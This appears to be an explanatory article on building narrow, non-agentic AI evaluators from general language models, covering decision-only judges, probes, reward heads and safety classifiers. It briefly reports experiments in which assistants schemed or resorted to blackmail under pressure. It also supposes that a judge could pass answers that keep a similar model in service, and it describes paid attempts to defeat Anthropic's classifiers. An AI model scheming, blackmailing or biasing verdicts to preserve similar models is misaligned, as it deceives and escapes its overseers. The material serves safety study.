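# Turning general language models into narrow, non-agentic evaluators

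## What is a narrow, non-agentic evaluator?

An evaluator, or judge, is an AI model that returns a verdict, a score or a probability about something a user shows it, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a message breaks a rule, or how likely a treatment is to work. Developers often use a general-purpose model for this, which is a language model trained on broad data and then trained further to follow instructions on many tasks. A narrow evaluator would only judge, and a non-agentic one would have no aims of its own that its verdicts could serve. A developer can achieve either property without the other.

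Suppose an evaluator must mark the answer "Paris" to the question "What is the capital of France?" The rubric (the written criteria that an evaluator must apply) covers only whether the answer is correct. One way to get a mark is to ask a chat assistant. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this with a prompt that begins "You are a helpful assistant acting as an impartial judge" and requests the word True or False with a brief explanation. The assistant can still write an essay or refuse, because the prompt does not restrict what it can output.

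Another way is to take a single number out of the model. For one version of its judge, *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) instructs a language model to return exactly one token, Yes or No. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.) The score then comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to those two tokens at the first position of its reply:

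s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to Yes, 0.15 to No, and 0.25 to the rest of its vocabulary. The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. This calculation excludes the other tokens, which could have started a hedge or an explanation.

Since September 2026 companies have sold systems built to work only in this second way. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes an early one, Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI. Jev takes text and returns only numbers, in answer to a yes/no question, a choice among listed options or a rating on a scale. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) reports that Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI followed. Google had its own by November, and *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) says it can evaluate 1,000 questions in one pass. TypeSafe calls these systems "System One models",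 but Willison prefers "decision models", which Saha also uses. An evaluator of this kind is a decision-only judge, which returns label probabilities and no generated text.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares 14 decision-only judges with four general-purpose setups using the same rubric. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the better answer in each of 350 pairs, the decision-only judges were right between 66.6% and 84.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% when it answered immediately and 93.1% when it could reason first. The best decision-only judge was therefore about as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but 8.5 percentage points less accurate than GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

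### How a general-purpose model is made

A general-purpose model starts as a neural network with random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train it on an enormous body of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program adjusts the weights to lower the penalty and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and styles of argument. It also learns how people grade, rule and criticise, because the text includes marked essays, court opinions and book reviews.

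A model at this stage only continues documents. Given a question, it may produce four more questions, since lists of questions are common. In instruction tuning, developers teach the model to answer by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Here the examples are requests paired with good replies. The penalty works as before, but the text to predict is now a helpful reply.

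Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward may reflect people's preferences, an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests, or the verdict of another evaluator. Unlike pretraining, which rewards agreement with existing text, reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score.

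LawZero, a non-profit research organisation launched by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, thinks that both pretraining and reinforcement learning can leave a model with goals that nobody intended. Its paper *Goals Without Authors* argues that pretraining teaches a model to imitate people who are expressing aims, and that reinforcement learning then moves it away from forecasting the full range of human text and towards behaving as a coherent agent. LawZero cites a 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues for this trade-off. The supporting evidence is mostly experiments in which finished assistants schemed or resorted to blackmail under pressure. LawZero grants that these set-ups were partly contrived and that such studies do not necessarily trace the behaviour to a particular stage of training.

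The result is an assistant because the later training stages reward useful replies to whatever people ask. It can judge because people ask for judgments, among other things, and pretraining has already supplied most of what judging needs. Breadth seems to help. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the most competent systems in any one domain are general, and that most specialised models are general models with some fine-tuning.

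A language model's native probabilities concern which words come next, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts them with the probability that a claim is true. Given the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", a predictor of truth should return something like 0.05, however often people write such sentences. The score s above, like every score read out of such a model, is strictly the probability of a word, so how well it estimates the probability of being right has to be measured. Subramanian measured the average gap between the probability a judge gave and how often its verdicts were correct, and found a gap of 0.019 for Jev and between 0.038 and 0.087 for the general-purpose judges.

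### What agency consists of

LawZero defines agency in terms of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues put a weighing scale near the bottom for affordances, since it can only display weights. A chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and drawing inferences from what one knows.

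Goal-directedness is harder to define. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal, and favours behaviour that leads to the preferred one. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns simply to match the labels in its data has no such preference, but they hold that it acquires one if it puts double weight on one class.

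That last example is debatable. A spam filter with doubled weight on spam will flag too much mail, but it doesn't flag messages in order to achieve anything. The aim behind its bias belongs to the developer who set the weight. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a more useful criterion for evaluators in a footnote: a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs, in a minimal sense, if those consequences influence the outputs in some way.

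LawZero considers a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three components. In practice, such a system can choose and carry out actions over several steps in pursuit of a goal. LawZero calls agency explicit when ordinary program code (a scaffold) keeps calling a model until a task is done, so the goal is outside the model, in code that anyone can read. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that comes from the trained model itself without anyone having specified it.

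### Restricted output, restricted ability, absence of goals

Calling an evaluator "narrow" or "just a classifier" can mean that it has any of three properties. Restricted output limits what a system can emit or do, for example by allowing only one label from a fixed list and no tool calls. Restricted ability means that the model itself lacks certain knowledge or skills, whatever output its developer allows. Absence of goals means that the model doesn't choose its answer based on the effects the answer will have. Ordinary examples show that a system can have some of these properties without the others.

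| System | Restricted output | Restricted ability | Absence of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes, legal moves only | Yes, chess only | No, it plays to win |
| General-purpose model limited to "safe" or "unsafe" | Yes | No | The limit leaves this open |
| Broad pretrained text predictor | No | No | Yes, considered as a predictor |
| Small text predictor trained only on recipes | No, it writes freely | Yes | Yes, considered as a predictor |
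| Assistant with tools | No | No | No, it pursues at least the user's task |

The model limited to "safe" or "unsafe" most resembles current products. Labeling a laboratory procedure correctly requires some knowledge of chemistry, and limiting the model's output to two words removes none of that knowledge. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes such a system. The general-purpose model Qwen3.5, lightly fine-tuned, runs in full on every question. The restriction is applied only at the end, when the software converts only the model's scores for the permitted answer letters into probabilities.

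Even when each answer is restricted, a program can combine many answers to do things a single answer can't, as hobbyists showed within days of Jev's release. Willison reports that Kyle Pena turned Jev into a chatbot by repeatedly asking it a multiple-choice question about which symbol comes next, given the user's question and the reply so far. Andy Gayton used it to play the sliding-puzzle game 2048. Willison says the chatbot was terrible, but it is unclear whether Jev lacks the ability to converse or whether this is just a clumsy way to get at it.

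Limiting a judge to the outputs "pass" and "fail" does not guarantee that it is indifferent to the effects of its verdicts. Even with one bit per verdict, it could in principle express a preference by passing answers that would keep a similar model in service.

The broad text predictor is the opposite case, a system with wide knowledge and no goals. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a model trained to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, although it has learned a great deal about chemistry, law and persuasion. Their claim is about the training objective, and goal-directed behavior can easily appear when the model is used. People with purposes wrote most of the text, so a model that continues a passage in which someone pursues a goal will often imitate the pursuit. A scaffold, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning can add goals more directly.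 LawZero's Scientist AI is an attempt to train a predictor that stays free of goals.

### Who uses evaluators, and why they want them narrow

AI developers make heavy use of language-model judges, and Subramanian lists model evaluation, data filtering and reward modelling as the common uses. In evaluation, or benchmarking, a judge marks thousands of answers that no person has time to read. In data filtering, it discards poor text before a model trains on it. In reward modelling, its verdict becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, so its mistakes pass into the next model. OpenAI has offered customers "graders" for reward modelling that compare a model's answer with a reference answer and return a grade from 0 to 1. It is now withdrawing them along with the evaluation and fine-tuning workflows they support.

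Businesses can use these evaluators for more routine tasks. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a customer who writes that a company has charged them twice and that they need a refund today. The support system has to determine which team should handle the message, how urgent it is and whether the customer wants a refund, none of which requires a paragraph of prose. Questions in medicine and law can take the same form. Fornasiere and colleagues would ask their predictor whether a drug will treat a given lung disease, for example, and a legal counterpart would be whether a contract clause covers a set of facts. In these fields, though, a wrong answer affects a patient or a litigant, who may reasonably want reasons.

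The most obvious reason to make an evaluator narrow is cost. According to Willison's *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), Jev costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens, OpenAI's equivalent costs 10 cents, and neither company charges for output. OpenAI also claims, in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), that its API answers up to ten times faster than the same model, GPT-6 Luna, does through the company's standard interface. In Subramanian's sharpest comparison, the task was to pick the best of sixteen answers to a prompt. Sixteen calls to Jev, plus one reference answer for it to check against, cost $0.0051 per prompt, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost $0.0827. Jev's top choice was correct for 90.8% of the prompts on which the study scored accuracy, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 also wrote the reference answer, so Jev still depended on an expensive general-purpose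 model for the hard part of the task.

The other motive is safety, and here people mean different things by "narrow". Michaud and colleagues mean restricted ability. A model that knows less may have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge relevant to weapons, and may be easier to understand and verify. They add that acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, so a world of narrow tool AI, which supplies information or analysis and leaves action to people, may carry less risk of losing control. These arguments motivate their research, but their experiments study how to make narrow models and do not test whether such models are safer.

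In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposes placing a non-agentic predictor, which can know a great deal but should have no goals, between an untrusted AI agent and the world. For each action the agent proposes, the predictor estimates the probability of harm, and the system rejects the action if harm is likely. Ignorance would be a defect because the predictor has to foresee harm, but a hidden preference about which actions go through would be worse.

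The commercial products' savings come from restricting output. Neither form of the safety argument follows from that restriction, and in one respect it makes safety harder to check. An assistant's explanation of its verdict may be unreliable, as Willison notes, but a bare number comes with no explanation to examine. When Willison had Jev rate every city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?", Cupertino scored highest and East Palo Alto lowest, with no indication of why.

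## How is a general language model turned into an evaluator?

Developers can get verdicts from a general-purpose model without changing it, or they can retrain the whole network on tens of thousands of graded examples. Between these extremes, they can change how software reads the model's output or attach a small new part to the network. The lighter methods take few resources and are easy to undo, but the heavier ones often produce a more accurate judge if there is enough data to train it.

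### Rubrics and schemas

The simplest evaluator is a general-purpose model with a rubric in its prompt. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, use such a judge to decide whether an AI agent has completed its task. In slightly simplified notation, their judge is

g_θ(rubric, transcript) = (verdict, score, rationale)

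where g is the model and θ stands for its weights. The verdict is pass or fail, the score lies between 0 and 1, and the rationale is one sentence. Since θ stays fixed, the developer can improve the judge only by rewriting the rubric.

Quinn and colleagues automate the rewriting with RubricForge, a system that has the judge mark transcripts whose true outcome is known and then revises the rubric based on the judge's mistakes. They tested it with a 7-billion-parameter model and 173 transcripts from a simulated customer-service desk, where a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. On transcripts not used for tuning, the judge passed 11.5% of the failed attempts, compared with 17.3% under a generic rubric. They emphasise this figure because a false pass lets a broken agent through, while a false fail only leads to a retry. But the verdicts under the two rubrics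 differed on just three transcripts, and the gain in overall agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). The fall in false passes comes from the same three transcripts, so the evidence for it is no stronger.

A schema is a formal description of the permitted output, such as a record whose "classification" field must be true or false. Unlike a prompt, it can enforce a format. At each step, the software running the model finds which tokens could still lead to a valid record, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and picks from the rest. This requires no training data and doesn't change the model's weights.

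How tightly a schema restricts the output depends on its fields. *Luna-2* (Goel, Dsouza and colleagues, 2026) compares its own evaluator with a GPT-4.1 judge that must return a free-text explanation followed by a true-or-false classification. This schema limits the classification to one bit but lets the explanation contain anything. The order of the fields also matters, because a language model writes from left to right. Here the explanation comes first, so it can influence the classification. The judge trained in *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) to compare answers writes its scores before its reasons. This lets the developer save time by stopping it after the scores, but it also means that the written reasons can't have affected those scores.

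### Reading the probabilities of the labels

Before a language model picks a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Software can take the logits of the permitted labels and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function. For labels with logits z₁, z₂, ..., z_K, the probability of label i is

P(i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + ... + exp(z_K))

With the labels Yes and No, this gives the earlier score s, because the rest of the vocabulary cancels out. When there are only two labels, A and B, the result depends only on the gap between their logits:

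P(A) = σ(z_A − z_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Developers often use this for pairwise judgement, in which the evaluator decides which of two answers to the same question is better. Suppose the evaluator sees answer A first and gives logits of 2.1 for A and 0.6 for B. The gap is 1.5, so A gets a probability of 0.82. The developer then runs the evaluator again with B first. The gap in A's favour falls to 0.6, so A gets 0.65. The average, 0.73, is a better estimate than either figure alone. The difference, 0.17, measures position bias, which is the effect of the answers' order on the verdict.

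If we assume, as a rough approximation, that the effects of content and position on the logits add up, A's content contributes 1.05 and coming first contributes 0.45. A then wins in both orders, by 1.05 + 0.45 = 1.5 when it comes first and by 1.05 − 0.45 = 0.6 when it comes second. If A's content contributed only 0.3, A would win by 0.75 when it came first and lose by 0.15 when it came second. This fits the observation in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that position bias is most pronounced when the answers are close in quality.

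### How large position bias is, and what reduces it

Position bias varies widely between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three small models judge 1,120 pairs of answers, each in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B.

Larger models tend to show less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) presents each pair of answers in both orders and measures how far the share of wins for the answer labelled A is from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure captures only a net lean, so a judge that often changed its verdict when the order was swapped would still score zero if it favoured A and B equally often.

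The lean was towards the first answer in the worked example, but it can also be towards the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three models compared summaries, and Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in 142 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second in 68 of these and whichever came first in 38.

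An evaluator that scores one answer at a time can't favor an answer for its position among the others, but the order of the criteria in the rubric can still affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that swapping the order of the criteria changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. This matters when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several answers.

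The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge the two answers in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of model calls. Researchers who test judges often use a stricter rule. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports "consistent accuracy", which counts a judge as correct only if it picks the better answer both times. A judge that picks at random scores 25% under this rule instead of 50%, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero.

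Developers can also reduce position bias during training. Zhu and colleagues add a copy of each training example with the answers and their scores swapped, so that position no longer predicts the verdict. In reinforcement learning, a developer can reward the judge both for being right and for giving the same verdict in both orders. Consistency alone would be a poor target, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would also be consistent.

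### Probes on internal activations

A verdict is only the end of a long computation. Each layer of the network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next, and a developer can train a small classifier to read them. Such a classifier is a probe. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(W·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, and the weights W and the constant b are the only things that training adjusts. The model being read stays as it was.

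Probes add almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

Their probe watches for harmful content while a model is still writing, which creates a problem for training. Each label covers a whole conversation, but the probe must give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards 0.5 throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's logit over the last 16 tokens, giving z̄_t at token t, and weight the loss by how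 strongly the probe suspects harm there:

L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_u exp(z̄_u)

Here y is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The harmless opening of a harmful conversation gets little weight, so the probe can score it as harmless without much penalty. In a harmless conversation, a confident prediction of harm at any point gets a large weight and a large penalty.

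Probes can also recover information that is missing from a judge's verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, examined 64 evaluators with downloadable weights and 0.36 billion to 405 billion parameters on 14 datasets. The main comparison used 50 judges that produce verdicts. The hardest test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the answer that looks better is worse. Even after averaging over both answer orders, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on the same judges' activations matched them 84.6% of the time.

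The probes may simply have learned to prefer short answers, since a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right about 80% of the time on this benchmark. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length and position, and retrained the probes. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. Surface features therefore account for much of the original accuracy, but the activations also contain some information about which answer people prefer that those nine features don't explain.

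The comparison also favours the probes because they learn from human labels on the same benchmark, while the verdicts use none. A probe raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4%, and light fine-tuning on the same labels raised it to 72.4%.

The advantage also shrinks or disappears on other tasks. Across eight pairwise benchmarks, a simpler probe averaged 69.4%, compared with 62.5% for the order-averaged verdicts, but the probe was slightly worse on two of them. It gave no benefit on two further benchmarks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. A probe trained on one benchmark also failed when applied to another without new labels. The researchers show that the recovered information was present and that editing the activations could change the verdict, but they do not establish that the judges used this information to reach their verdicts.

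Poor output is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. On LLMBar, the judge's verdicts were worse than chance even though the model had some of the information needed to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Reward heads

A reward model takes a question q and one answer a and returns a single number, r(q, a). To build one, developers typically replace the final layer of a language model, which produces a logit for every token, with a reward head, a layer that has one output. They then train the reward head, usually along with the rest of the network, on pairs of answers where a person or another model has marked which is better.

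The training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores. If a_w is the preferred answer and a_l the other, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(q, a_w) − r(q, a_l))

If the preferred answer scores 1.8 and the other scores 0.3, the difference is 1.5, the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to the human choice, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.70, and training would raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, so a score of 1.8 has no meaning by itself, unlike a mark on a scale that a rubric defines.

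A reward model reads each answer separately, so it can't favour the first of two, but it can still favour long answers if the people who labelled the training data did. Like other judges, it can also lose information at the last step. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that readings from a middle layer of reward models followed human preferences more closely than the final score did, by 0.2 to 0.3 in rank correlation.

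A reward head restricts output more firmly than a schema does. A developer can quickly remove a schema, which is a rule in the surrounding software, but a network with a reward head can't write text until someone reattaches a layer that produces tokens. The rest of the network may still retain most of what it learned in pretraining.

### Fine-tuning on verdicts

Developers can also keep the model's ability to write and train it to write verdicts. Singh and colleagues describe a pairwise judge as a mapping

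(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

from a question and two responses to an optional piece of reasoning C and a verdict V. All the common training methods start from inputs for which the developer knows the right verdict. They differ in what else they need.

Supervised fine-tuning requires written verdicts for the model to imitate. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each input several times and kept the outputs that reached the right verdict. The new judge learned to predict those outputs token by token, with the same loss function as in pretraining. Their training sets contained 70,000 examples for mathematics and 10,000 for multiple-choice questions across many subjects. Each example paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model, so that the judge couldn't succeed by recognising one model's style.

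Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, also uses the outputs that reached the wrong verdict. For an input x with a good output y⁺ and a bad one y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model before training, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes between the two. The formula has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry loss. In place of a score from a reward head, it uses how much more likely the model has become to write each output. Training raises the good output relative to the bad one, so the judge learns from mistakes as well as from models to copy.

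In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning, gives a verdict and receives a reward if the verdict is right. This removes the need to collect a teacher's written reasoning and lets the judge find ways of reasoning that the teacher didn't use. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so the reasoning may not explain how the judge reached it.

When another model supplies the labels, the new judge can inherit its errors. Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM on 100,000 verdicts from GPT-4 and reported more than 90% agreement with GPT-4. This shows that JudgeLM learned to imitate GPT-4, but not that its verdicts are correct. Training data also becomes outdated. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on responses from weaker, older models generally did worse on responses from stronger, newer ones.

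Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added alongside the original weights, which stay fixed. Goel and colleagues use it to train a separate set of these matrices, called an adapter, for each kind of verdict. Each adapter is about 3% of the size of the base model, so hundreds of evaluators can share one copy of the model on a single processor. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, computed with a softmax over only the permitted labels.

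This loss teaches the model to rank "true" against "false" correctly. Goel and colleagues write that it teaches the model to give irrelevant tokens negligible probability, but their formula doesn't do that directly, because the logits of all other tokens cancel out. Those tokens don't affect the result because the software reads only the "true" and "false" labels.

### What each method changes

| Method | Change to the model | Data needed | Property affected |
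|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a rubric | None | None, or some labelled cases for tuning the rubric | None reliably |
| Schema | None; software blocks some tokens | None | Restricted output, except in free-text fields |
| Label probabilities | None; software reads only certain logits | None | Restricted output |
| Probe | None; a small classifier reads the activations | Hundreds of labelled cases or more | Restricted output for the probe, not for the model it reads |
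| Reward head | New output layer, and usually changes to the other weights | Pairs with a preferred answer | Restricted output |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Some or all weights | Cases with good written verdicts | Ability may change, but the method does not aim to remove any |
| DPO | Some or all weights | Cases with good and bad written verdicts | As for supervised fine-tuning |
| Reinforcement learning | Some or all weights | Cases with known verdicts | As for supervised fine-tuning |

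The last column doesn't list absence of goals because none of these methods aims for it. They obtain or reward correct labels, which a model could give for many different reasons. A developer can also combine the methods, for instance by fine-tuning a judge and then reading only its label probabilities.

### Safety classifiers built from general models

Companies already use such evaluators to check what people ask AI systems and what the systems reply. Meta built an early one, Llama Guard, by fine-tuning the general-purpose model Llama 2 7B on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). Training took 500 steps on one machine. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by codes for any rules the text breaks, and software can take a score from the probability of the first token.

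On the remaining data, Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses. This measure combines precision (the share of flagged items that were harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that were flagged), and a perfect score is 1. Llama Guard scored 0.847 on a moderation dataset from OpenAI and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The drop doesn't have a single clear cause, because both datasets follow different rules from those in Llama Guard's training data, and the proportion of harmful items also affects the measure.

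A classifier can learn one fixed policy from examples, or read a policy each time it classifies something. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to read the policy. In some training examples, they deleted the rule that a message broke and changed the label to "safe", so the model had to check which rules were in its prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models also read the policy each time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer supplies a written policy and some content, and the model returns its reasoning and a label. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

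OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are fine-tuned versions of its open general-purpose models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The company's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports a test in which a model must label each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the models they were fine-tuned from. A mistake under any one policy counts as a failure, so the error rate for a single policy would be lower.

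The fine-tuning specialised the safeguard models for classification but left their general ability almost untouched, so they are not narrow in ability. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 80.9% on a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, compared with 81.3% for the original. OpenAI recommends the safeguard models only for classification but also tested them as chatbots, because anyone who downloads them can use them that way.

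Reading a policy and reasoning about it takes a lot of compute. OpenAI uses a related internal model, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by reinforcement learning to match human experts' verdicts. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute. The company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first to choose which content needs review. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

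To build Luna-2, Galileo AI fine-tunes small language models with LoRA and reads each verdict from a single token. One version, based on Llama 3.2 3B, checks whether an answer is supported by the documents supplied with it. It achieved an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for the same Llama model without fine-tuning and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 when it reasoned through each case three times. On detecting prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), Luna-2 scored 0.94, the Llama model without fine-tuning 0.71, and GPT-4.1 0.97.

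Goel and colleagues report that Luna-2 costs about one cent per 1,000 evaluations and responds in 150 milliseconds, compared with about three seconds for GPT-4.1. They give GPT-4.1's cost for the same number of evaluations as $2.00 in one place and $3.60 in another. Luna-2 is much cheaper on either figure. It is unclear how much data a new evaluator needs, because they say that 2,000 to 5,000 training examples are enough but describe datasets of 30,000 to 100,000. They also describe the scores as calibrated, but F1 doesn't test whether verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

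Anthropic combines a probe with a fine-tuned model. Its Constitutional Classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and learn from synthetic examples based on written rules about what is allowed. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model they protected. In the newer system, a probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every conversation. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation too, and the system combines their logits:

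z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues found that the two kinds of classifier make somewhat different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1%.

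The system would have refused 0.05% of queries during that month. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the original classifiers, but that figure is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refused. In Cunningham and colleagues' direct comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production queries and an intermediate design without a probe refused 0.036%. The final system uses much less compute than the intermediate one but refuses slightly more queries.

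Missed harmful content is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues recorded one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts by people paid to defeat the final system, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the intermediate design. The final system's failure rate is lower, but with only one failure the difference could easily be due to chance.

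## Can instructions alone keep a general model to an interpreter's role?

The easiest way to confine a general-purpose model is to write its role into the prompt, which anyone with a chat assistant can do. Law and medicine provide informative test cases. Some US judges have asked assistants what words in legal texts mean, and medical researchers have told assistants to advise doctors without making decisions for them.

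### A judge asks ChatGPT about landscaping

In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom, of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, proposed that courts consider using language models to interpret legal texts. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. Someone was injured on the trampoline, and the contractor's insurance covered "landscaping". According to Newsom's opinion, excerpted in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), both sides argued over the word's ordinary meaning, which is how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. He asked ChatGPT what the word means and whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was yes, but the contractor lost because the insurance application had denied any construction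 of recreational or playground equipment (Colorado Lawyer, 2026).

In a second opinion, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked about "physically restrained", a phrase the court had to apply to a threat made with a gun. Newsom had reasoned in *Snell* that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of text, from Hemingway to gossip magazines and comment threads. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), supporters add that a model may be more accurate than a judge with a dictionary, and that it costs little. They also expect more consistency, since judges can now pick whichever dictionary suits them. Another judge, Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals, asked a model a more factual question in an animal-cruelty case, whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour when it is 98 degrees outside.

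In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) doubt that training data helps in the way Newsom describes. A model asked to define a word may be repeating descriptions from dictionaries, textbooks and language forums, and people can describe a word differently from how they use it.

A judge who asks such a question gives the model the narrow job of reporting how other people understand a word, without considering who ought to win. If the model is doing that job, its answer should stay the same when the question is harmlessly reworded and should match the answers of ordinary speakers, both of which researchers can test.

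### What happens when the wording changes

In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi (2025) took five interpretive questions from earlier work by Hoffman and Arbel, two supporters of the idea, and generated 2,000 paraphrases of each. The answers were considerably sensitive to wording, and remained so when Choi changed the off-the-shelf model, the way it had been trained, or the method of turning its output into an answer.

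Five questions is a small sample of legal disputes, even with many rephrasings. Purushothama and colleagues used 138 insurance scenarios and 15 models. In one scenario, a minor accident damages the GPS unit in a driver's car, and the model must decide whether the policy's cover for car accessories applies. The researchers instructed the model to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand the key term. They asked each question in nine ways. Some wordings reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the driver was *not* covered, some asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, and two offered lettered options in different orders. The researchers took the verdict from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" (or of the option letters) at the start of the reply.

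The models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario (15 models, 138 scenarios). Changing "do you agree that he is covered?" to "do you agree that he is not covered?" moved the share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and by 46 points in its instruction-tuned version.

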